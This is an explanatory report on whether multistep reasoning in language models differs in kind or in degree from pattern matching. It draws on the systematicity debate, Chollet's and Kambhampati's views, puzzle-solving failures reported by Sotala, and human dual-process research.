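# Pattern matching and multistep reasoning in language models: a difference in kind or of degree?

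## What the question asks

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in a text from the words before it. This looks like pattern matching on a very large scale. Several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of such networks. AGI is expected to do something that looks different, which is to put together a chain of inferences about a problem that nobody has solved before. Researchers disagree about whether the two activities differ in kind or only in degree, partly because people on opposite sides often use "pattern", "reasoning" and "kind" in different senses.

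### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training runs through trillions of tokens and compares these probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The penalty at each position is

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

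so a probability of 0.5 for the actual token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. An optimisation procedure then shifts the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers the average penalty. Nothing in the formula mentions truth or logic. But a good deal of text is hard to predict without knowledge of its subject, and the token after "the atomic number of radon is" is one example. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks this makes next-word prediction a special task, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026): it demands grammar and also considerable knowledge of the world.

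The network is a stack of layers. Tokens enter at the bottom as lists of numbers, each layer mixes in information from earlier positions and transforms the result, and the top layer produces the probabilities. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so each token gets the same number of successive stages of computation whether the question is hard or easy. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multistep reasoning in language models, treats this fixed depth as the main limit on what a model can work out without writing out intermediate steps.

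A model can get around the limit by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces before its answer and then reads back as input. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a result from the last layer of one pass is available to the first layer of the next. According to a July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers came upon the technique in 2022. They found that including worked examples in the prompt, or just telling the model to think step by step, improved answers to simple problems in logic and mathematics.

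Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to do this unprompted, calling the result a reasoning model. The usual method is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. This method suits mathematics and programming, where checking is mechanical. When the program marks only the final answer, the training puts no direct pressure on the steps. Researchers separately dispute whether those steps produce the answer.

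It is puzzling that language models, which learn by imitating statistical patterns, can reason at all. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) write in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that a network trained this way ought to map similar inputs to similar outputs, while breaking a problem into steps seems to be an entirely different strategy.

### Six routes to "radon"

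One short question from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is enough to separate the main concepts: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, at 86, so the answer is radon, element 86.

A model could answer "radon" by *memorisation*, which means repeating a stored answer to a question it has already seen. The question appears in a public post, so a later model may have trained on a page that includes both the question and its answer. Greenblatt left the full fact-composition question sets out of the public code to reduce this kind of leakage.

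*Association* is moving from one item to another because the two have occurred together or are alike. "Tesla" and "radon" occur together for reasons unrelated to Nikola Tesla's age. For example, *Impact of temporal variability of radon concentration in workplaces* reports measurements made with monitors from a Czech manufacturer called TESLA. Enough text like this could raise the probability of "radon" whenever a prompt contains "Tesla" and a request for an element.

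*Pattern matching* is treating a new case as an instance of a learned type and giving the response learned for that type. Suppose the type is questions that ask for the element whose atomic number equals a famous person's age at death. Most famous people die between 60 and 90, so the answer is usually between neodymium (60) and thorium (90). A system that always gives a well-known element from that range, such as gold, mercury, lead or radon, will sometimes be right.

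In *analogy*, a system applies the relations in one case to another case whose objects may look quite different. Suppose the prompt includes a solved example in which Einstein died at 76 and element 76 is osmium. The system can apply the same two relations, from person to age at death and from number to element, to Tesla. The example supplies the form of the solution, but the system still has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon.

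*Multistep inference* reaches a conclusion through intermediate conclusions, each used to reach the next. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model can recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Each step from a known fact to the next is a hop, and the unstated middle item, here 86, is the bridge entity. The model can write down the 86, or it can make both hops inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. A model that has stored only Tesla's dates of birth and death must also calculate his age. If it subtracts the years and ignores the months, it gets 87 and answers "francium". We would learn more about how the model reached its answer from that mistake than from the correct answer.

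*Ad hoc reasoning* is multistep inference in which the chain of steps was not available beforehand and has to be put together for the problem. Whether the Tesla question needs it depends on the model's training. A model trained on thousands of nested questions already has a routine for solving the inner question first and then the rest. If a model was trained on facts about people and facts about elements, but never on a question that uses one to answer the other, it has to work out that an age can serve as an atomic number. Both models may go through exactly the same steps, so "ad hoc" describes how a problem relates to a model's training history, which outsiders seldom know in full.

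The concepts also overlap. The standing routine can be classed as pattern matching by how the model recognises the problem, or as multistep inference by how it carries out the solution. Psychological definitions overlap in the same way. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind taxonomy of cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning. Yet they include analogical reasoning as reasoning, and they define fluid reasoning, their nearest equivalent to ad hoc reasoning, as identifying patterns and applying them to novel problems.

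All six routes end in the same word, so we can't tell from the word alone which route a model took. Some routes are shortcuts, regularities that give the right answer without the intermediate steps. Careful question-writing makes shortcuts rarer. Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose question forms for which always naming the most likely answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. The set also leaves out phrases like "17th US president", which are so common that they work almost as a second name for Andrew Johnson and let the model skip a hop. Recent models answer a fair share of the questions with nothing written down. With such precautions, success across a whole set is hard to attribute to luck, though any one answer could still be a fluke.

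### What people expect of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than large language models. Shane Legg proposed it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. As Burnell and colleagues recount, the book's definition already required systems to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created.

Later definitions variously measure performance on tasks, the replacement of human labour, a profile of mental abilities, or the speed of learning new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used each kind of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance-based definition. Announcements of AGI therefore convey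 little unless they include a definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman expressed much the same view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

In this report, AGI means an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, the definition given in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists ten such abilities and weights them equally. One is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems that a person cannot solve by relying exclusively on learned habits, schemas and scripts. Because of the word "exclusively", the reasoner can use any amount of learned material, as long as that material is not enough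 on its own to solve the problem.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the definition on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This makes little difference here, because a fast adapter also has to cope with problems it has no solution for. François Chollet raises a more serious worry, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) restates. Benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can increase skill with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason. A high score, like the right answer in the radon problem, can therefore be reached in more than one way.

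People expect ad hoc reasoning of AGI in particular mostly because of the work they want it to do. That work includes proving open conjectures in mathematics, which have no stored proof, and explaining experimental results that contradict accepted theory, which no one has explained yet. It also includes making long plans, and no body of text covers more than a small fraction of the possible ones. Twenty decisions with three options each make about 3.5 billion possible courses of action, and the best choice at the fifteenth decision may depend on what went wrong at the fourth.

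A new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in an order that nobody had tried. Much of the disagreement is about what finding that order involves, and whether a good enough sense of which step usually helps in which situation would be enough to find it.

### Four senses of "in kind"

More data, more layers or more practice would remove a difference in degree but not a difference in kind. At least four differences could remain, and each requires its own sort of evidence.

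The computational sense concerns what a system can compute at all, however it is trained. Suppose someone proves that no network with a fixed number of layers can solve large enough problems of a certain type in one forward pass, but that a network that writes down intermediate steps can. That would be evidence for a difference in kind, while a construction that solves the same problems in one pass would be evidence against it. Such results show what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may never produce it.

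In the generalisation sense, the question is how far a skill extends beyond the cases it was learned from. Someone with a procedure for the Tesla question can apply it to obscure people, odd wording and longer chains. Suppose a model can combine two facts when it has seen them combined in training, but fails on new combinations of facts it knows equally well, and keeps failing however many more examples of the same sort it gets. That would be evidence for a difference in kind. If the range of cases models can handle instead grows steadily with data and size, until no test separates the pattern matcher from the reasoner, that would be evidence against it.

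In the mechanism sense, the question is about the process inside the model. If researchers could find the 86 in the model's internal activity, replace it with 80 and watch the answer change to "mercury", they would have good evidence that the model used the bridge entity to reach its answer. If the model gave other correct answers with no trace of an intermediate number, two processes would be at work, as a difference in kind predicts. If the same components handled both sorts of case and a single answer typically drew on some of each process, that would count against a difference in kind. Test scores are only indirect evidence about the process. Burnell and colleagues designed their framework to measure what a system accomplishes and deliberately left aside how, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr.

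The normative sense concerns answering to reasons. A person who concludes "radon" because Tesla died at 86 ought to give up that conclusion if the ground for it fails. If they are told that Tesla really died in January 1936, at 79, they should switch to gold, element 79. A system that accepts the new date but sticks with "radon", or that cites grounds that played no part in its answer, is evidence for a difference in kind. A system that revises its conclusions as far as the grounds require, and catches its own mistakes, is evidence against one. Observation is less able to settle the question in this sense than in the others, because someone may hold that answering to reasons takes more than behaving as if one did, and no test will settle whether a system meets that standard.

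Even simple programs can differ in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers below 100, one by looking up the product in a table of 10,000 entries and the other by long multiplication. On that range they compute the same function, so there is no computational difference between them, although their internal processes have almost nothing in common. They do differ in generalisation, because the table has no entry for 123 × 45. Extending the table to a million entries would cover all whole numbers below 1,000 without changing the mechanism. The difference becomes computational only when the numbers have no upper bound, since no finite table covers them all. The programs do not differ in understanding, because neither has any grasp of why carrying works.

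Nadgir and colleagues argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of one spectrum. They place tasks on it by how much of the preceding text the next token depends on, which is a little for step-by-step reasoning and a lot for pattern recognition. Because that quantity varies in small increments, choosing it as the measure already strongly favors the answer "degree". The two could still differ in kind by some other measure.

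The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2026 still disagreed widely, and they were not all addressing the same sense of the question. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University made a claim about mechanism. He said that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a human would, but he also thought it more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. This is mainly a demand about generalisation. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them in fields where results are hard to check.

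## Arguments that the gap is one of kind, and arguments that it is one of degree

The oldest arguments for a difference in kind predate language models by decades and concerned small networks and imaginary machines. People now apply these arguments to language models, but not all of them still hold.

### Thoughts with parts

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the project of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units. Today's language models descend from those networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a philosopher and a psychologist, argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could not serve as a theory of thought. Their argument has five steps:

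1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn's name for this is systematicity.
2. The pattern is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Whoever can build one already has everything needed to build the other.
4. A network does not have to build thoughts out of parts. It can have one internal state for the first thought and an unrelated state for the second, and so it could have either without the other.
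5. At the level of thoughts, therefore, the mind is not a network of that sort.

They compare learning a language from a phrase book with learning it as a native speaker. A traveller with a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each page of the book is independent of the rest. Native speakers can have gaps like that in their vocabulary, such as knowing the word "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", but never in their grammar.

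Inference works the same way. Someone who sees that "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" implies "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" can also see, without being taught separately, that it implies "Ann introduced someone to Claire". Both inferences depend on the form of the sentence, not on who Ann and Bill are. A system that had learned the first inference as a single item might not make the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits do. Their argument therefore concerns the mechanism a network uses, not the limits of what it can compute. It also suggests a test of generalisation, because a system that does not work with parts is liable to have gaps in what it can handle.

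Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to answer the challenge by training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. Some words in these languages stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. In the language that Lake and Baroni also gave to people, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right. So "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. The network receives examples but never the rules, and its weights stay fixed during the test, so it has to infer the meanings of the words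 from those examples.

Twenty-five people gave the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled answers from its probabilities, and always right when they took its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni mixed human-style mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate people make them, so the closeness of the first two figures means less than it seems to. The perfect score is better evidence that an ordinary network can learn to recombine words.

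The special training also reduced errors on an older benchmark, in which a network is shown "jump" once by itself and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The same type of network failed 99% of these items after ordinary training and 0.2% after the special training. But the specially trained network failed every item when the benchmark required longer outputs than those in training, and on a second benchmark it failed every sentence with an unfamiliar, more complex structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but that it will not enable a standard network to handle episodes that don't.

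Critics think even this is too generous. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if one ignores the arbitrary choice of words and colours. The network could have memorised the combinations and worked out only which word went with which operation. In its worst episode, it got 41% of the answers right and confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times".

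Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found similar trouble with rules only slightly outside the training range. Their main objection, though, would stand even if the network had made no mistakes. The original challenge was to explain systematicity, and showing that a network behaves systematically doesn't explain it. In a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a grammar with two names and one relation explains why every speaker has all four. A list of the sentences would cover the language perfectly but wouldn't explain this, because a list could just as easily have three entries.

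That is a fair reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it makes their argument less useful for judging AI. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can handle new problems cares much more about whether it has gaps than about whether its design guarantees that it has none. Symbol systems carry no strict guarantee either. As Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, one can write a grammar in which "a" may only come first, though it will be more complicated. A network that has to predict a vast amount of text with a limited number of weights is under a comparable pressure towards simplicity, since reusing parts takes fewer weights than storing every sentence separately. Systematicity would then come from training, and in Lake and Baroni's experiment it extended about as far as the training did. That looks like a difference of degree in the generalisation sense. The human participants were not fully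 systematic either, and got one answer in five wrong.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever the tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the present one and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block held that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the conversations. If he is right, intelligence depends on the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

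Block only needed the machine to be conceivable, and no one could build it. If each word of a conversation has five sensible continuations, there are 5¹⁵⁰ conversations of 150 words, or about 7 × 10¹⁰⁴, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This limits what a sceptic can say about real systems, because a network with a trillion weights that copes with a wide and unpredictable range of conversations can't be a table of them. It must be using regularities that many conversations have in common.

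We can't infer from a model's size which regularities it has learned. A model that answers questions about atomic numbers might have learned how to combine two facts, or it might have learned that the answer is usually a well-known heavy metal. Both take far less space than a lookup table. So there are many possibilities between the pure lookup in Block's example and reasoning, and most current sceptics place language models somewhere between the two.

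### Stored programs and approximate retrieval

François Chollet makes the best-known argument that the gap is one of kind. He argues that training gives a model a huge stock of small programs, which are reusable ways of answering certain types of question. Given a prompt, the model retrieves a program that fits or interpolates by blending several neighbouring ones. A really new problem may have no solution among these programs or their blends, in which case the solver has to build a new program from parts. Chollet holds that language models cannot do this, and that more data and more weights only make the stock denser. The pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax argues in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) that if Chollet is right, models seem to reason only because they have so many known problems to match against, and no amount of scaling will let them do an AI researcher's job.

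This argument about generalisation goes with a definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks were from that experience. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge become equally good at a game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent. But efficiency comes in degrees, so the definition alone gives no reason to expect a difference in kind. The argument also requires the claim that interpolation can never produce a new program.

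Chain of thought makes that claim hard to defend. Even if every step a model writes is an interpolation, the sequence of steps may occur nowhere in its training text, and a new sequence of operations is a new program. Chollet seems to have accepted something like this. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he said it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, and guessed that it worked by searching among possible chains of thought.

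Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), draws the line in a slightly different place. Ruthenis argues that a model retrieves the stored template closest to the problem, fills in some details and solves that. A person may also start from a template but then reworks it until it fits the actual problem. Ruthenis compares this to colouring in an irregular shape with a pencil or covering it with paper cut-outs of geometrical figures. With enough cut-outs, the second method can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, so Ruthenis grants that both methods would end up with the same results. Ruthenis objects to the resources the template method needs, which is a milder form of Block's problem of size. Ruthenis thought the method might reach its limit at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.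 Models have since gone far past that level, so either the template method needs fewer resources than Ruthenis supposed or the models do something else as well.

Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar argument when he describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, a language model seldom returns a stored record exactly, and instead produces something resembling the text that would have followed in its training data. When asked for a plan, it can therefore give one that resembles good plans without having worked out what each action requires and changes. One way to test this claim is to give everything in a problem an unfamiliar name. If the model retrieves by resemblance, it should do much worse, even though the logic of the problem stays the same.

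The theory's weak point is that "approximate" is vague. If a model can adapt what it retrieves only a little, the theory predicts that it will fail on problems with unfamiliar wording. If it can adapt the material as much as the problem requires, "approximate retrieval" is another name for reasoning from what one knows, which people also do. Anyone who uses the phrase to mark a difference in kind needs to say how much adaptation it allows.

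### Generating thoughts and judging them

In a February 2025 post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth gave a more specific account of what models lack. He argues that thinking through a hard problem requires both generating thoughts and assessing whether they are any good, and that language models have no separate part that does the assessing. If he is right, a longer chain of thought won't fix the problem, because a model that starts with a wrong approach will continue with it.

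How much a missing assessor would matter depends on the task. In long multiplication, the previous steps determine the next one, so a good enough generator needs no assessor. In programming, someone can run the program to see whether it works, which provides an outside check. A missing assessor would matter most in choosing a research question, because a bad choice can look promising for months.

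One case in Sotala's experiments seems to fit Harth's argument well. The puzzle asks for the fewest moves that will bring six named pieces on a three-by-three grid, with three empty squares, into a given arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, wrote in its chain of thought that it had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution included a move that slid one piece onto another, and pieces disappeared from the diagrams and came back. When Sotala asked about that move, Claude found one thing wrong with it but repeated the illegal part. Other models moved pieces diagonally, but they acknowledged that this was illegal once Sotala pointed it out.

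So the models could often evaluate a step when asked, but failed to do so unprompted. This is a serious weakness, but it does not show that they need a separate component for checking. One network can write a step in one pass and evaluate it in a later one, and reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought in which the check comes early enough to correct the answer. Such training might gradually make self-checking more reliable, which would make the difference one of degree. However, a network may miss the same errors when checking its work as it did when producing it, as Claude's double-checking suggests.

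### Is every step a recognition?

The main argument on the other side starts from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet see why it must accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then another, without end.

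The usual moral is that nobody can turn every rule of inference into a premise, so at some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without consulting a further statement that permits it. The argument for a difference of degree adds that, to take this step, the reasoner has to recognize that the case is of a certain type and respond as that type requires, which is how we defined pattern matching. A chain of inferences is then a series of such recognitions plus a record of what they have established. A system that can do one well can do fifty, provided that it rarely makes mistakes and keeps an accurate record. If so, the mechanism of reasoning contains nothing that pattern matching lacks.

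One may object that "recognition" covers two different processes, exact matching and responding to similarity. A program that checks formal proofs also applies rules without consulting further rules, by testing whether two strings of symbols are identical. A network responds to similarity, which comes in degrees, so it may accept a fallacy that looks enough like a valid argument. Carroll's regress shows that rules need something to apply them, and either method can do this. The difference between the methods shows up mostly in long chains of reasoning, where small error rates accumulate.

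The argument also has to explain how a reasoner chooses a step. Recognizing that a step is valid isn't enough, because there are always infinitely many valid steps and nearly all are useless. For example, "Tesla died at 86" implies "Tesla died at 86 or the moon is made of cheese". A defender can reply that choosing is also recognition, because an experienced solver sees that a situation calls for a certain move. That is probably right when the problem resembles earlier ones. When it doesn't, the solver has to try something, notice that it leads nowhere, go back and remember not to try it again. Noticing a dead end could also be called recognition, but the argument doesn't yet explain where the solver gets the policy of trying, abandoning and returning, which governs the order of the recognitions.

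Sotala's sliding puzzle shows that a model can know a suitable procedure but not use it until a question prompts it to. Given the concrete puzzle, GPT-4.5 moved pieces until they were in place and claimed that its thirty moves were the minimum. Claude 3.7 also did badly. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve this type of puzzle in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Then, given the same pieces, it wrote and ran a program that found the correct answer of fifteen moves.

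A reader of Sotala's post showed without any search that fifteen moves is the minimum, by adding up the horizontal and vertical steps each piece has to travel. The distances are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, which makes 15. Each move shifts one piece by one square, so no legal solution can take fewer than fifteen moves. OpenAI's o4-mini-high found a fifteen-move solution for this reader but justified it by an exhaustive search. Adding up distances is an old trick, and each part of the argument is easy to recognise, but the model did not apply it here.

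Even if choice could be explained entirely as recognition, that would not make the difference between pattern matching and multistep reasoning one of degree. Long multiplication, for example, consists of single-digit products that most people recall from memory and a record of the digits to carry, yet it works for numbers that no table covers. The argument from recognition does refute the view that reasoning needs a special ingredient found in no single act of pattern matching. But the way steps combine, and how reliably their results are recorded, can change how far a skill extends and even what a system can compute.

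It also doesn't address the normative sense. The Tortoise is at fault because it ought to accept Z, given what it has already accepted. A description of recognitions can be correct about what a reasoner will do next and still leave open whether the reasoner takes its premises as grounds for the conclusion.

### Which results should change a mind

General arguments leave much of the question open, so a lot depends on which test results each side would accept as evidence against its view. In June 2024, eggsyntax was undecided about whether language models could reason in general, meaning think carefully step by step, including in unfamiliar situations. The post listed three bodies of evidence against this: models did badly at planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, at planning trips and meetings, and at ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of visual puzzles. It also gave a 65% probability that the existing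 architecture, with added tools, would improve enough to do original AI research.

Almost immediately, a reader found that one of the three, the study of trips and meetings, was full of errors. For example, one problem asked for a fourteen-day trip with stays of five, four and seven days. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Kambhampati's group tested it on the blocks problems. Eggsyntax reports in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) that o1-preview scored 97.8% on the ordinary version, up from a previous best of 57.6%. With the wording disguised, it scored 52.8%, while earlier models had scored at most 4.3%. Eggsyntax raised the 65% to 80%.

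The jump on the disguised version matters more than the near-perfect score on the ordinary one, because approximate retrieval is least likely to produce it. The remaining gap between 52.8% and 97.8% still suggests that familiar words helped the model, as they might help a person. Eggsyntax had complained earlier that the disguise was needlessly hard, with objects that could "feast" one another, and that the most heavily disguised problems would be nearly incomprehensible to a human reader. On ARC-AGI the new model improved greatly on OpenAI's GPT-4o but only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, so that result is weak evidence of what the new training had added. In a later introduction to the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considered the question settled, saw no fundamental limit in the architecture, and put the chance that such models would reach AGI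 at 80% if progress continued as expected.

Sotala argued differently in April 2025, citing the puzzle as one of several surprising failures in otherwise capable models. Claude kept asking a user several questions at once after being told to ask exactly one at a time. In a story about two federal agents who had legal authority to enter a haunted hospital, it had them pose as health inspectors, as characters in such stories often do. Sotala inferred that if so much training had not generalised to tasks this simple, the approach probably could not cope with real novelty. Sotala also wrote that later success on the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" of an ability to reach AGI, because developers could easily train models on them.

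This is sound if developers trained on the tasks. Suppose a general reasoner passes the puzzle 95% of the time whether or not its developer trained on it, while a model without general reasoning passes 95% of the time if its developer trained on it and 10% of the time if not. If there is a 90% chance that the developer trained on it, the general reasoner has a 95% chance of passing and the other model about 87%, so a pass is very weak evidence of general reasoning. If there is a 20% chance, the figures are 95% and 27%, and a pass should multiply the odds in favour of general reasoning by three and a half. A pass is no evidence at all only if the developer certainly trained on the task. Sotala could therefore take the failures seriously and dismiss later successes without contradiction, because the failures came before anyone had a reason to train on those tasks.

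If a sceptic extended the claim from these tasks to all tasks, the thesis would become untestable. Developers cannot have trained a model on a problem written after its training ended, unless the problem closely resembles an older one. A sceptic who attributes every success on such problems to a sufficiently close stored template is no longer making a testable prediction. No agreed measure exists that could rule out that explanation. As one reader of Sotala's post remarked, nobody has a principled way to say what is out of distribution for a model that has absorbed a large share of human knowledge.

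Sotala did not go that far, but said that a return to the earlier pace at which larger models generalised better would also be a reason to change position. Sotala predicted that models would keep getting better scores on benchmarks and on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers, but would produce few novel results and would not generalise outside those fields. At first Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not alter this picture. Readers reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini-high could solve the puzzle, but Sotala lowered the estimate to at most 30% for a different reason. A model could learn to ask itself repeatedly whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted what came before, and that habit might catch most of the errors in the post.

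Some of the prediction has since failed. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks, and AI systems proved much more famous conjectures later that year. Those results are novel, but they come from mathematics, where results can be checked and Harth's missing assessor matters least. Harth's own forecast of more than ten years runs to 2035, so it is too early to call it wrong. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reported in March that the first models had reached about human level on SimpleBench, a test of simple problems in everyday settings.

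The surprising failures have not disappeared. *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, an account by one user who had built agents to check the model's work, describes recurring errors that a good high-school student would spot immediately. The same model solved Knuth's problem. Sotala had argued that failures on easy tasks showed a general inability to deal with new ones, but Opus 4.6 fails at some easy tasks and still sometimes succeeds at new ones.

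## Human reasoning as a point of comparison

People also fail at easy problems and sometimes solve hard new ones, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one kind of process or two produces this behavior. If there are two, a machine with only one of them lacks a process that people have. But if people rely on a single kind, anyone who says language models merely match patterns has to explain why the same process counts as reasoning in a person.

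### James on association and reasoning

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), granted that much human thinking is association, and that such thinking is often sensible. A dinner bell makes us expect dinner because the two have come together before. But association only reproduces past experience, so people who rely on it are stuck when they meet objects unlike any they know. James therefore proposed defining reasoning by the ability to deal with new cases.

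In one of his examples, a stove fills a railway carriage with smoke in winter while the train waits to depart. A passenger asks the brakeman to stop the smoke, and he replies that it will stop when the train moves, because it always does. The brakeman has connected two whole events that he has often seen together. A passenger who had never seen the stove could have reached the same answer in steps. For the stove to stop smoking, smoke must flow freely out of the mouth of its pipe. A fluid leaves a pipe faster when another fluid streams across the opening. Once the train moves, air will stream across the stovepipe, so the carriage will clear.

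In general, the reasoner notices that the case S has an attribute M, recalls that things with M also have P, and concludes that S will have P. James called the ability to notice M sagacity and the ability to recall its connection to P learning. He thought sagacity was rarer, because every object has countless attributes and most of them don't lead to a useful conclusion.

James applied the same standard to animals. A friend's terrier, shown a dirty boat and told to fetch the sponge, ran to the house and came back with it. James put this down to association, since the dog had seen people clean boats with sponges. It might have been reasoning if the dog had found no sponge and brought a mop, because it would then have had to pick out the attribute that mattered, the capacity to soak up water. This is a test of generalisation, and much recent work on language models also removes the familiar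 answer to see what the system does instead.

James's definition separates reasoning from association more neatly than his full account does. Once the passenger has thought of smoke leaving the pipe, the law about fluids comes to mind by association, and it comes easily because that idea has few other associates. Similarity also helps with sagacity, since someone who sees one case and thinks of four others like it is more likely to notice what all five have in common. So reasoning works on an extracted attribute while habit works on a whole object, but the steps are associations in both. James's account can therefore be used to argue that models don't reason, because they never extract the attribute, or that they do, because association is enough once they have extracted it.

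### The case for two systems

In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, Steven Sloman (1996) made a firmer distinction, arguing that the mind has one reasoning system that works by association and another that manipulates symbols according to rules. For example, someone working out change at a till may think of the answer immediately or have to do the arithmetic.

Intuitive and deliberate reasoning feel different, but that doesn't show that they come from two systems, because one system could work in different ways on different occasions. Sloman therefore looked for problems to which a person holds two contradictory answers at the same time, a condition he called Criterion S. He had in mind something like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads still look unequal after one has measured them. Seeing and knowing must be separate in that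 case because they disagree. If a reasoning problem had the same effect, reasoning would have to involve two systems.

Sloman's best-known case is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 80% to 90% of people choose the second. But suppose that 1,000 women fit the description, and that 20 of them are bank tellers, of whom 18 are active feminists. The probabilities are then 2% and 1.8%, and no choice of numbers can make the second larger than the first. Sloman reported that he could follow this proof and accept it while still feeling that Linda was more likely to be a feminist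 bank teller.

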